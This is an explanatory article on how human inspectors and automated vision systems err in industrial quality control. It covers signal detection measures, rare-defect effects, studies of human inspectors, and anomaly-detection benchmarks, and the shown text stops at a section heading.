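# Human and machine errors in industrial quality oversight, and how to divide the work between them

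## What counts as an error in inspection and process control?

Industrial quality control ensures that manufactured goods, and the processes that make them, meet their requirements. Its two main branches are inspection and process control. In inspection, people or machines judge finished or part-finished items and separate the acceptable from the unacceptable. In process control, a person or an automatic controller watches measurements from the running process and changes a setting when they drift. People once did nearly all of this work. Cameras, sensors and software now do much of it, usually alongside people, and both people and machines make mistakes.

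The 2015 edition of ISO 9000, the international vocabulary standard for quality, defined inspection as "determination of conformity to specified requirements", as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' entry *Inspection*. ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced that edition and modified some definitions. The agency's entry *Defect*, also taken from the 2015 edition, limits the word to failed requirements related to an item's intended or specified use, and notes that the distinction between defects and other failed requirements matters in product liability. Inspection researchers use "defective" more loosely, for any item that should fail its inspection.

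A circuit-board factory uses both inspection and process control. Kujawińska and Vogt (2015), in *Human Factors in Visual Quality Control*, studied inspection at a plant in the automotive industry, where workers examined every board at fourfold magnification, switched to tenfold when unsure, and sent defective boards to repair or scrap. The reflow oven, which melts solder to fix components to the board, relies on process control. In an example from the trade publication I-Connect007, the heater runs at 200°C, and the controller adds heat when a sensor registers a drop, without anyone judging a board. A board's actual temperature also depends on its mass, the conveyor's speed and the airflow, so a controller can hold the heater exactly on target while the boards come out wrong.

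Inspection compares an item with a specification, whereas statistical process control, as Prins describes it in *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*, compares what is happening today with what happened previously. An error in process control is therefore a wrong conclusion about whether the process has changed, which leads the operator or controller either to correct a process that was running normally or to leave alone one that has shifted. *Remedial actions*, guidance on measurement processes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes pure chance among the causes of an alarm that call for no correction. A needless correction can push a steady process off target, and control charts are meant to limit this over-adjustment.

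### The four outcomes of an inspection

An item is either good or defective, and the inspector, human or machine, either accepts or rejects it.

| | Item is defective | Item is good |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | True reject | False reject |
| Accepted | Miss | True accept |

The detection rate is the share of defective items that the inspector rejects, and the false reject rate is the share of good items that the inspector rejects. Neither depends on the defect rate, which is the share of items that are defective before inspection. Researchers often call a true reject a "hit" and a false reject a "false alarm".

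A miss becomes an escape only if every later check also passes the item and it leaves the plant. The factory Kujawińska and Vogt studied had five inspections in sequence, so a soldering defect that the first worker overlooked could still be found at the second, fourth or fifth.

Using the table requires knowing which items are really defective. A British standard, BSI's *Guide to quality control and performance improvement using qualitative (attribute) data* (2003), calls for an "operational definition" of each characteristic, consisting of a criterion, a prescribed examination and a yes-or-no decision. The definition should mean the same thing to different people on different days. Words such as "uniform" or "good" do not meet that requirement. If the definition is loose, two inspectors can disagree about a scratch and nobody can show which of them made the error.

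### Sensitivity and threshold

An inspector who rejects items more readily catches more defects but also rejects more good items. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to reject from the inspector's ability to tell good items from bad.

Every item yields some amount of evidence that it is defective, such as the darkness of a mark or a score from an image-analysis program. Good items yield some too, because dust, reflections and harmless texture can resemble faults. The theory treats the evidence from good items as one bell curve and the evidence from defective items as a second curve of the same width, further along the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The threshold is a point on the same scale, and the inspector rejects every item beyond it. In terms of the two rates:

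d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false reject rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the inspector is guessing. At d′ = 2 the curves still overlap a good deal, and by d′ = 4 the task is fairly easy.

BSI illustrates the point with two doctors who look for the same abnormality, and the arithmetic is the same for two inspectors. Inspector A detects 93% of defective items and rejects 31% of good ones. Inspector B detects 72% and rejects 8%. A's d′ is 1.48 + 0.50 and B's is 0.58 + 1.41, which both come to about 2, so they are equally good at telling defective items from good ones but set different thresholds for rejecting an item. Given 1,000 defective and 1,000 good items, A would miss 70 and falsely reject 310, while B would miss 280 and falsely reject 80. Telling A to be less strict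 would reduce false rejections but increase misses, giving results like B's. To reduce both kinds of error, a plant has to raise d′, for instance through training, better workstations or clearer standards.

Machines have the same two properties, a threshold and noise. A worked example in the British standard describes a gauge that accepts or rejects parts with a tolerance of ±0.2 mm. The gauge should always reject a part 0.24 mm under size, but it accepts the part on 9 of 20 passes. It accepts a part 0.28 mm under size on 3 of 20 passes, and never accepts one 0.32 mm under size. The gauge's effective limit is about 0.04 mm too far out, which is a misplaced threshold. The inconsistency from one pass to the next is noise, and changing the threshold will not remove it.

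People do not always set the threshold where the circumstances call for it. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998), ten subjects accepted or rejected computer-generated images of chips under varying defect rates and payoffs. In the best-fitting model, subjects weighed the expected value of each decision, with a correction for "sluggish beta", the tendency to move the threshold in the right direction but not far enough.

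The formula for d′ is an approximation because it assumes the two curves have equal width. Embrey (1976) tested the theory using the inspection of photographs of nuclear particles and found that the version with unequal widths fitted the data. When the widths differ, the formula gives somewhat different values of d′ for the same inspector at different thresholds, so small differences between inspectors should carry little weight.

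### Looking, then judging

Signal detection theory assumes that the inspector has already seen the evidence and has to judge it. On a large sheet of glass or a crowded circuit board, the inspector first has to find the place to look. Colin Drury, a specialist in the human factors of inspection, combined search and judgment in a single model in *Inspection of Sheet Materials* (1975). One experiment measured how well glass inspectors located known defects in flat sheets. In another, the inspectors looked straight at a small dot and decided whether it was above or below the required standard. Drury used the model's parameters from these experiments to predict performance in the factory.

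In its simplest form the model is a product:

detection rate = probability of finding the defect × probability of judging it correctly once found

A miss can therefore come from never looking at the defect or from seeing it and letting it go. A false reject requires both steps: the inspector notices something on a good item and then mistakes it for a fault. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* reports that across 11 data sets, the model's predictions of hits and false alarms had correlations above 0.8 with the observed figures in all but one case. It also notes that too little inspection time leads to misses and too much leads to false alarms. Under the model, this happens because a longer search turns up more suspicious marks, real and spurious, for the inspector to judge.

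Researchers have separated the two steps in factory work too. *Quality control in the optical industry* (2009) tested 18 expert and novice inspectors of eyeglass lenses on detection and on accept-or-reject decisions, separately and together, and based a training programme on the differences between the groups. The most detailed figures for each step, though, come from aircraft maintenance, in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996). Twelve experienced airline inspectors searched for cracks around rivets in metal panels while cameras recorded them. If an inspector passed a cracked rivet without pausing, the analysts counted a search failure. If the inspector paused at it, moved the flashlight or head for another view and then moved on, the analysts counted a decision failure.

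The eleven inspectors with usable video each located only 44% to 69% of the cracked rivets, and their accuracy in judging the cracks they located varied far more. Inspectors 2 and 11 searched about equally well, locating 49% and 46%. Inspector 2 then judged only 44% of the located cracks correctly, while Inspector 11 judged 93% correctly, so their overall detection rates were 20% and 43%. Decision training would suit Inspector 2 but do little for Inspector 11, whose misses nearly all came from search.

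Inspector 6 reported every rivet that prompted a pause, cracked or sound, and so showed no discrimination in the decision step. The inspector's overall figures, 60% detection and 5% false calls, still give a respectable d′ of about 1.9, because few sound rivets prompted a pause. A d′ computed from overall results can therefore hide the step in which an inspector tells cracked rivets from sound ones. False calls also mattered little in this setting, because the inspectors expected a follow-up test with instruments.

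### When defects are rare

Suppose that 0.1% of 100,000 parts are defective, and that an inspection catches 90% of the defective parts and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones.

| | Defective | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Accepted | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 rejected parts, only 90, or about 8%, are defective, so the reject bin holds about eleven good parts for every bad one. The inspection still cuts defects among accepted parts from 1,000 per million to about 100 per million. Most rejects are good because good parts outnumber defective ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly rejecting 1% of the good parts adds more to the bin than correctly rejecting 90% of the defective ones. If 10% of parts were defective, the same inspector would reject 9,000 defective parts and 900 good ones, and about 91% of rejects would be defective.

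Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this. It is 98.99% here, but a machine that accepted every part would score 99.9% and catch no defects. Accuracy counts correct acceptances and correct rejections together, so when almost every part is good, it reflects little besides the handling of good parts. A claim that an inspector or a camera is "99% accurate" is close to uninformative without the detection rate, the false reject rate and the defect rate.

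Inspection stops being worthwhile when defects are very rare. Some production lines reach defect rates of one in a million, at which the same inspection would produce about 10,000 false rejects for each defective part. Drury argues in the paper with See that human detection becomes ineffective at such rates, and that plants should look for the precursors of defects instead. The practical case for process control over inspection is that a known shift in the average of a process means defects will be more common, even if nobody has found one.

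### What the two errors cost

Misses and false rejects affect different people. See and colleagues link misses to quality escapes, and false alarms to higher production costs and waste. The producer bears the cost of a false reject immediately, through a scrapped part, an unneeded repair or a second inspection. A miss costs little if the next station catches the defect, but a defect that escapes can lead to returns, lost business and, in fields such as aircraft maintenance, injury or death.

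In the example of 100,000 parts there were 999 false rejects and 10 misses. Their total costs are equal when a miss costs about 100 times as much as a false reject. False rejects are probably the bigger problem for a decorative cap, and misses for a brake component, so no single threshold is right for both products. Feedback can also move the threshold without anyone intending it. BSI warns that inspectors who hear only about their misses may start to reject more good items, which protects the customer at the producer's expense.

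### Error rate and error pattern

A detection rate of 90% is an average, so it doesn't show which defects made up the missed 10%, when they got through, or whether they were clustered. Those facts make up the error pattern, which can be very different in two inspections with the same detection rate.

Over 32 weeks, inspections at the circuit-board plant identified 4,165 defects. Workers at the first two stations found 81% of assembly defects and 80% of soldering defects but only 31% of impurities, and the worker who applied the protective coating found 11% of coating defects. Kujawińska and Vogt attribute the gap to location, since a missing component has a known place on the board while a speck of dirt can be anywhere. Detection also varied with the time of day, rising from 41% on the first shift to 62% on the night shift for soldering defects at the second station but falling from 13% to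 3% at the coating station. These figures may overstate the inspectors' detection rates, because the 4,165 would not include a defect that got past all five stations.

Drury observes in *Integrating human factors models into statistical quality control* that inspection planners usually assume a constant rate of human error, although many studies show that both kinds of error change systematically with incoming quality, type of fault, complexity of the item and the individual inspector. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* presents a model for placing inspection stations along a production line that distinguishes "predictable" error, whose rates are known and constant, from "erratic" error, which varies at random.

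The value of a second check depends on the pattern of errors. Suppose all the accepted parts, including the ten defective ones missed among the 100,000, go to another inspector who also detects 90% of defects. If the second inspector's misses are independent of the first's, about one defective part will remain. But if all ten have the same kind of hairline crack and both inspectors overlook it, the second check will catch none of them.

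## What mistakes do human inspectors make?

Judi See, a human-factors researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, tested 82 people who inspect parts for US nuclear weapons to measure how well they inspect and whether a second inspector helps (*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 2015). The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones. That gives a d′ of only about 1.4, where a higher d′ means inspectors are better at telling defective parts from good ones.

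*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes a test using foil tabs from components that are critical to safety and to detonation. Every participant had routinely inspected parts for at least a year, and practised until they reached 90% accuracy before the test began. Each then judged 100 tabs, taking about a minute per tab, and rated their confidence in every decision. Afterwards, each judged 40 tabs that an earlier inspector had judged with low or medium confidence.

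Early results suggested that this second review might improve accuracy, but the final analysis showed that it was neither effective nor efficient. One likely reason is that defects the first inspector passed with high confidence never reached the second. Another is that a tab that puzzled one experienced inspector often puzzled the next.

A factory study from four decades earlier found a similar detection rate but few false rejects. In *Studies of Visual Inspection*, Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973) had nine IBM inspectors examine integrated-circuit chips through a microscope for a few seconds each. The chips worked electrically, but 18% had visible faults. The inspectors accepted 23% of the faulty chips and rejected only 2% of the good ones, a d′ of roughly 2.8. They behaved as if rejecting a good chip were the worse mistake, although their job was to remove faulty ones. Inspectors who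 discriminate poorly can therefore reach the same detection rate of about 80% as inspectors who discriminate well, by rejecting far more items.

### The 20–30% figure

Papers on inspection often state that people make errors 20% to 30% of the time. See and colleagues apply this range to complex tasks, citing a 1975 work by Drury and Fox. For very simple accept-or-reject tasks, they give a minimum of one error in 1,000, citing Swain and Guttmann. Kujawińska and Vogt credit the 20% to 30% range to a different paper by Drury and quote Swain and Guttmann as estimating 3% to 10% for simple tasks, so the numbers have clearly changed as authors repeated them.

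The range is also ambiguous, because "error" can mean any wrong decision or only a missed defect. The IBM inspectors were wrong in about 6% of their decisions but missed 23% of the faulty chips, so whether they fall inside the range or far outside it depends on which meaning is used. See treats the figure as a detection rate, comparing the 85% in the weapons study with an industry average of 80%. A detection rate leaves out false rejects, which were the larger problem in the weapons study.

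Inspectors' detection rates also vary, so a plant cannot apply one fixed figure to its own line. Kujawińska and Vogt list earlier field studies in which effectiveness ranged from 45% to 100% for soldering defects and was 52% for routine inspection of highway bridges. See and colleagues cite a detection rate of around 50% for liquid penetrant testing, in which an inspector looks for dye that has seeped into surface cracks.

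Second-hand figures like these still serve as the benchmark for new machines. *DualFusionNet* (2026), a paper on automated inspection of fabric surfaces, quotes a human "detection accuracy" of 60–75% from the textile literature and compares it with its own system's 99.74% accuracy. It concludes that the system would cut misses from 25–40% to below 1%, but overall accuracy doesn't show how many defects are missed.

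### Search and time pressure

The airline inspectors in the FAA study never paused at many of the cracked rivets they missed. Schoonard and colleagues found a partial explanation for this kind of error when they recorded the eye movements of eight inspectors viewing slides of chips. The inspectors looked mostly at the middle of the chip, where the features were most complex, and relatively neglected the edges.

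Where inspectors look does not fully explain what they miss, though. In the microscope test, the easiest fault to find was at the edge, because it was conspicuous enough to notice in peripheral vision. The inspectors did worst on two faults in the circuit pattern: adjacent features that touched and features that had become too narrow. They missed 56% of these, although the faults required little judgment once noticed.

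Schoonard and colleagues then varied the time allowed for each chip. The table gives the share of faulty chips that the inspectors missed.

| Time per chip, relative to normal | All faults | Too little clearance at the edge | Touching or narrowed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 29.6% | 5.0% | 86.4% |
| Normal | 23.2% | 6.4% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 times | 16.5% | 3.4% | 46.0% |
| 2 times | 18.0% | 2.9% | 46.5% |
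| 3 times | 16.4% | 4.6% | 42.6% |

Hurrying reduced detection most for the faults that were already hardest to see. Giving inspectors 50% more time brought almost all the available improvement, and tripling the time brought no measurable further gain. Even with triple the time, the inspectors missed more than 40% of the touching or narrowed features. False rejects did not change reliably with pace.

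An inspector can work quickly without being rushed. Among the five IBM inspectors whose eye-movement records could be compared with their accuracy, the two most accurate were also the fastest. The FAA study found the reverse on aircraft, where more deliberate inspectors tended to do better. Samples of five and twelve people are too small to settle the question, and inspecting a chip that fits in one microscope view is very different from inspecting a fuselage.

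Inspectors miss some defects because the image shows them poorly or not at all. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks and had five inspectors view them twice. Most of the variation in the results came from differences between cracks, though inspectors also differed appreciably. Turning a tight crack by a few degrees relative to the X-ray beam can remove its contrast completely, and an inspector then can't see it however carefully they look.

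### Monotony and rare defects

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as time passes on a monotonous task. Factory managers have good reason to worry about it, but the classic experiments differ from most inspection. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that participants in those experiments watched for signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas someone reading a medical image can look until satisfied. Inspecting parts on a fast conveyor resembles the experiments, while inspecting a chip under a microscope is more like reading a medical image.

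The IBM inspectors showed no change in accuracy within half-day sessions or across four of them. But nearly one chip in five was faulty, so they had more to keep them alert than most inspectors do. See and colleagues repeat a recommendation to limit continuous inspection to two hours, while *DualFusionNet* quotes a limit of 10 to 30 minutes for textiles. These limits differ too much to support a general rule, so a plant would do better to measure how detection changes during a session at its own stations.

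People also miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005. Misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). When targets are scarce, searchers may demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they may give up sooner when they have found nothing.

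*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", which is a very large shift, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices, so experience probably doesn't protect against the effect.

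This result may not apply fully to factories, because none of the pooled experiments used manufactured parts. They used medical images, simulated baggage, everyday objects, shapes and letters. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that the average is somewhat inflated. The shift was also larger when participants were told after every decision whether they were right, which seldom happens on a production line.

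*Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) provides the nearest industrial evidence. In laboratory inspection tasks, people adjusted their threshold to a new defect rate between sessions if they received feedback, and within a session if someone warned them of the change. Inspectors on a real line will therefore probably miss a larger share of defects when defects become rare, though the increase may not be the fourfold one Wolfe found. A test in which 18% of chips are faulty may also overstate the share of defects that inspectors catch in their daily work if only one item in a thousand there is defective.

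### Vague standards and pressure to pass

An inspector can find a mark, look at it carefully and still decide wrongly because the standard is unclear. Schoonard and colleagues judged in advance that 27 of their 990 chips were borderline. Excluding these reduced the overall error rate by 29% and the miss rate from 23.2% to 16.5%.

They also showed that people can misapply a precise rule. One fault was a solder bump that had lost more than a set proportion of its volume. Nine people judged photographs of borderline examples and accepted 86% of the faulty ones. They were comparing diameters, and a modest loss of diameter means a much larger loss of volume.

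A vague standard can also lead inspectors to reject too much. PharmTech (2010) describes a manufacturer whose inspectors were rejecting stoppers for spots so small that supervisors could not see them even when an inspector pointed them out. The inspectors had no reference to compare against, so they had come to treat any dot they could see as a defect. The company set a minimum size and gave each inspector a printed chart of spot sizes, and within one shift the defect level returned to its usual 2–5%. The case resembles a finding that Caruso and colleagues discuss, in which people who sort items without feedback widen their idea of a category as its members become rarer. The same thing may have happened here, or the inspectors may never have had a definition of a defective spot.

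Pressure from production is harder to measure. Kujawińska and Vogt write that production workers, often the inspector's colleagues, want their work approved because their pay depends on it, and that managers want fewer repeat inspections. After visiting several factories, Schoonard and colleagues had the informal impression that quotas could eventually affect inspectors' decisions. Neither team measured the effect, so its size remains unknown.

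The most detailed accounts of inspectors' working conditions come from nuclear power plants, where examiners use ultrasound to look for cracks in welds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that examiners at two plants missed flaws that were clearly visible when others later reviewed the recorded data. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) draws on such incidents and on interviews with examiners, and finds that time pressure, poor communication and vague procedures led to missed flaws.

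Some inspection errors are not the inspector's fault, and retraining would not prevent them. At the North Anna plant, examiners missed five large flaws, and later modelling showed that their probes sent sound into the metal at 30 degrees instead of the specified 40. In another case, an examiner carried out the inspection correctly but on the wrong component, because the paperwork was wrong.

### How much inspectors differ

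The FAA study found large differences between inspectors. Eleven of the twelve reached a 90% detection rate at crack lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches, while the twelfth reached it only at 0.91 inches. Inspectors who did well on one task did not reliably do well on another, so a plant cannot use a single test to choose the best inspector for every task. Selecting inspectors by general ability has worked no better. See and colleagues report that in research on airport baggage screeners, no test or combination of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

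The IBM inspectors differed much less. Their miss rates averaged 23%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. Schoonard and colleagues noted that this small variation was contrary to the general assumption. The inspectors may have differed less because they had similar experience of one narrow task.

In both the weapons and the chip studies, accuracy depended more on the type of defect than on the inspector. In See's preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some defect types to about 90% for others. In the IBM study, inspectors missed from 6% to 56% of defects, depending on the type.

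Evidence on whether inspectors are consistent over time is mixed. In a review of earlier research, See concluded that an inspector's ability to detect defects is not stable. But the IBM inspectors made the same decision on 97% of chips when they saw them again two half-days later. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, for example when an inspector overlooks a narrowed feature every time.

Agreement between the IBM inspectors was nearly as high. All nine classified 79% of the chips the same way, and Schoonard and colleagues concluded that the inspectors' judgments were too alike for a second inspector to count as an independent check.

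People still disagree about defects in recent factory research, where they often supply the labels that machines learn from. In *Evaluation of different defect-inspection setups for injection molding parts* (2026), separate annotations of the same video frames matched 92% of the time on whether a frame showed a defect. The researchers settled the remaining cases by consensus before comparing their machines.

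### What people do well

Human vision is very good at finding faint patterns. Xia and colleagues show X-ray images in which a crack's contrast is only 0.3 times the background noise, and the crack is still easy to see. The eye picks up the line formed by several hundred neighbouring points that all differ slightly from the background in the same way, even though no single point stands out.

Inspectors also use more than their eyes. Aircraft inspectors shake parts, listen to them and feel for looseness, and the FAA study broadened its definition of visual inspection to include these checks. Embrey describes testers who recognised several kinds of fault in a vacuum cleaner by its sound, and inspectors who checked needles for straightness by rolling them under their palms. Some of the airline inspectors used the written instructions to work out where damage was likely, and inspected those places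 first.

Advocates of human inspection most often mention people's ability to recognise a defect that nobody has described. *Design of an aid to visual inspection workstation* (2016) argued that some critical defects turn up only once or twice a year and take unpredictable forms, so the image-analysis programs of the time could not recognise them all. This is good evidence that such defects exist, but it gives less support to the claim that people catch them. See and Schoonard both gave their inspectors a list of faults to look for, so neither experiment tested whether people can recognise undescribed defects. The low-prevalence effect also gives some reason to doubt that they can, since a defect that appears once a year is a very rare target.

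People can also ask why a defect occurred. At the stopper manufacturer, staff traced a rise in rejects to their own lack of a standard instead of continuing to blame the stoppers. Most evidence for this kind of reasoning comes from single cases like this one, which don't show how often inspectors identify the wrong cause.

### Which remedies work

Physical comparison standards are cheap, and the stopper case suggests that they can take effect within hours. However, the case shows only that rejections fell. PharmTech doesn't report how many defects inspectors missed before and after, and the company changed its definition of a defect when it handed out the charts.

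Training helps with some parts of the job more than others. In *Better Than Hit or Miss*, Peters, Stone and colleagues taught inspectors of metal castings to scan in regular rows. The inspectors then examined more of the surface, but still had trouble telling acceptable surfaces from unacceptable ones. Embrey found that certain combinations of training methods improved both sensitivity and threshold setting in laboratory inspection. Reaching a training target doesn't guarantee later performance. See's inspectors reached theirs, but went on to reject a third of the good tabs.

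More time per item helps up to a point, and the IBM results suggest trying a modest increase first. The case for breaks rests mostly on general research into vigilance. Breaks are sensible for monotonous work and cost little, but the chip inspectors' performance held steady over half a day, so fatigue may not be causing a plant's misses.

Feedback can harm inspection as well as improve it. Telling inspectors after every item whether they were right also teaches them how rare defects are, and they respond by rejecting fewer items. They then make fewer errors in total but miss more defects, which is a worse result for a part such as a brake component, where a missed defect is more serious than a false rejection.

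Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found a way to counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. They asked 102 students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of displays. In one condition, half of the students also saw 50 extra displays mixed in with the rest, which always contained a T, and learned the answer after each one. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms. The benefit came from making targets seem more common, and it depended on how often the extra displays contained the same kind of target, so a factory that added scratched items could not expect its inspectors to find more cracks.

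Becker and colleagues also list remedies that did not reduce the effect in earlier laboratory work, including showing searchers which areas they had not yet looked at and making them wait before answering. Having two people search has produced mixed results.

See and colleagues hoped that augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on the inspector's view, could almost eliminate the search step. *Human-Augmented Reality Interaction in Rebar Inspection* (2026) found no clear gain in a trial where people checked and corrected the spacing of steel reinforcing bars. Afterwards, 86.8% of spacings were within tolerance with the aid and 81.7% without it, but individual results varied so widely that a difference of this size could easily be chance.

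One factory reported better results from simpler changes. It had been losing about $298,000 a year to rejected products, according to an abstract in *Sample records for visual inspection process*. The plant introduced a fixed inspection sequence, switched to templates with less glare, used magnifying glasses less and stopped inspecting components that already went through an electrical test. Rejection costs and the defect percentage at customers' sites fell, and the inspectors had fewer headaches and less eye strain. Because the plant made these changes together, the results support them as a group but don't show which ones helped.

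## What mistakes do automated inspection systems make?

Most automated inspection systems use a camera and software that accepts or rejects each part based on its picture. An engineer can write the rules for that decision, or the software can learn from labelled pictures of defects or from pictures of good parts alone. Each method leads to different kinds of mistakes.

### Rules written by an engineer

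Rule-based machine vision measures features in an image and compares them with fixed limits. To check a bottle cap, for instance, a program finds the cap, separates it from the background by brightness, measures its height and tilt, and rejects the bottle if either is outside its limits. Engineers can trace a wrong decision to a particular measurement, so these systems are fairly easy to correct.

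The program checks only what somebody thought to measure. A cracked cap passes if its height and tilt are right. False rejects mostly come from harmless variation that alters a measurement. A drop of water on the rim can add to the apparent height, and a dimmer lamp can shift where the program places the cap's edge. Wider limits would prevent these false rejects but let through more crooked caps.

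The first weakness matters less when engineers can foresee more of the defects. *ISP-AD* (2025), which presents a large set of industrial inspection images, argues that manufacturers often know the causes of defects in advance, so inspection may not need to prepare for every possible fault. That is probably true of common defects, but less so of critical ones that appear once or twice a year in unpredictable forms.

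### Classifiers trained on labelled defects

A classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled "good", "scratch", "dent" and so on. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The trained network gives each new picture a score for every label, and the system rejects the part if the score for any defect passes a threshold.

Classifiers handle harmless variation better than fixed rules do, provided the training pictures include it. They are weak at detecting types of defect that were absent from training. A classifier may still reject a part with a new defect if the defect resembles a known one, but it may also label the part "good" if that is the closest match. Because defects are rare, a new production line can run for a long time before it produces enough examples of each type to train the classifier.

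Classifiers also copy errors from the people who label the pictures. Random errors seem to do little harm. In *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), adding 5% random errors to a defect detector's training labels lowered its average precision, a score between 0 and 1, by only 0.006. But people's labelling errors are often not random. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats them as structured and predictable, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) predicts that errors on items people find difficult will be harder to fix than random ones.

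The IBM chip inspectors missed 56% of the chips with touching or narrowed circuit features. If they had labelled a training set, more than half of those faulty chips would have been labelled "good", and a classifier would have learned to accept chips like them. If the same people had also labelled the test set, those acceptances would have been scored as correct, and the classifier's measured miss rate would have been lower than its true one.

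### Anomaly detection from good parts only

Anomaly detection avoids the need for pictures of defects. The software records what good parts look like and rejects any part that differs too much. A well-known example is PatchCore, which *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced. In the version that *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes, it works like this:

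1. A neural network already trained on everyday photographs divides each picture of a good part into 784 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. The system stores these descriptions. A few hundred pictures produce about 200,000 of them, so it keeps a smaller selection that still covers the full range.
3. For a new part, the system compares each patch with the stored ones and averages its distance from the nine closest.
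4. The largest of the 784 distances becomes the part's anomaly score.
5. The system rejects the part if the score is above a threshold.

Engineers can set the threshold without any defective parts. In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) held back one-eighth of their pictures of good parts and measured how far these were from the stored ones. They set the threshold at about 1.3 to 1.5 times the distance below which 95% of the values fell. This method gives some control over false rejects, but nobody knows how many defects the system will miss until defective parts arrive.

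The method produces false rejects because a large distance from the stored patches means only that a part looks unusual. A new but permitted shade of plastic can be further from them than a fine crack is. *ADClaw* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives changes in lighting as another reason a normal surface can look anomalous.

Misses often involve defects that barely change any single patch. Roming and colleagues' method often failed to flag missing pieces, such as a broken-off part of a wall plug or the absent contents of a vial, as well as very thin scratches and a single hair in fruit jelly. Where a piece is missing, the picture shows ordinary background, which may match a stored patch. Wu and colleagues make the same point about an intact part in the wrong position. One remedy is to bring back rules that count the parts and check where they are.

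Small defects are a problem for other anomaly detectors too. INP-Former reconstructs each picture from the normal patterns in it and scores how far the original differs from the reconstruction. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) found that it struggled more with small defects than with large ones, which had been expected to be harder because they leave less normal surface to work from. INP-Former flagged only 63.6% of the 250 test pictures with the smallest defects, at a threshold two standard deviations above the average score for good items. The calculation pooled 15 kinds of product, so a separate threshold for each might catch more.

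Defective parts can also end up in the training set of supposedly good parts. PatchCore would store the defective patch, and a later part with the same defect would match it closely and pass. The compression in step 2 may make this worse, because it favours patches that are unlike the rest. Chen (2026) found that ordinary anomaly detectors performed significantly worse as the share of defective items in the training set rose.

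### Defects that never reach the software

An automated system whose camera is above a part cannot find a defect on the underside, whatever method it uses, but a person can turn the part over.

A defect can also be in view but too small to show up clearly in the picture. The PatchCore version above shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. If a part 100 mm wide fills the frame, each pixel covers nearly half a millimetre, so a crack 0.1 mm wide spans about a fifth of a pixel's width. When Liang and Osorio Rivera doubled the width and height of the pictures, INP-Former located defects more precisely but ran 3.4 times slower. On a fast line, the time available per part may therefore limit how small a defect the system can find.

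### Current benchmark results

Researchers compare anomaly detectors on public image datasets. The best known is MVTec AD, which was released in 2019 and covers 15 kinds of product and surface. Papers usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen defective item a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%.

Leading methods now score so close to 100% on the MVTec AD benchmark that it barely distinguishes between them. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) therefore introduced eight harder inspection tasks in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, with challenges such as transparent and overlapping objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting. In November 2026, Liang and Osorio Rivera reported that the method INP-Former scored 99.7% on MVTec AD but only 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, even after they retrained it on the new products.

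In the signal detection model introduced earlier, with bell curves of equal width, d′ = √2 × z(AUROC). This gives INP-Former a d′ of about 3.8 on the old set and 0.5 on the new one. To catch 90% of defective items, it would have to reject about 0.5% of good items on the old set and 79% on the new one. These figures are rough because each AUROC is an average over several products.

PatchCore's scores also vary with the test set. Wu and colleagues report 98.5% on MVTec AD, 90.5% on VisA, and 80.0% on MVTec LOCO AD, which includes products with missing or misplaced parts. On a fourth set, GoodsAD, it scored 72.0%.

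Methods designed for MVTec AD 2 do better on it. In a competition based on the dataset, entrants mark the defective pixels and are scored by F1, which combines the share of defective pixels found with the share of marked pixels that are defective. In May 2026, Roming and colleagues reached 57.4%, compared with 53.8% for the best entry they cite from the previous year and 3.7% for PatchCore.

Marking the right pixels is harder than deciding whether to reject a part. *RoBiS* (2025) scored 51.0% on pixels but 79.6% on whole pictures. The second figure may be less impressive than it looks, because defective items outnumber good ones in the public test pictures, and a system that rejected everything there would get an F1 of at least 71%. *RoBiS* reports its result on hidden pictures, where the mix may be different.

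### Changes in lighting, background and product

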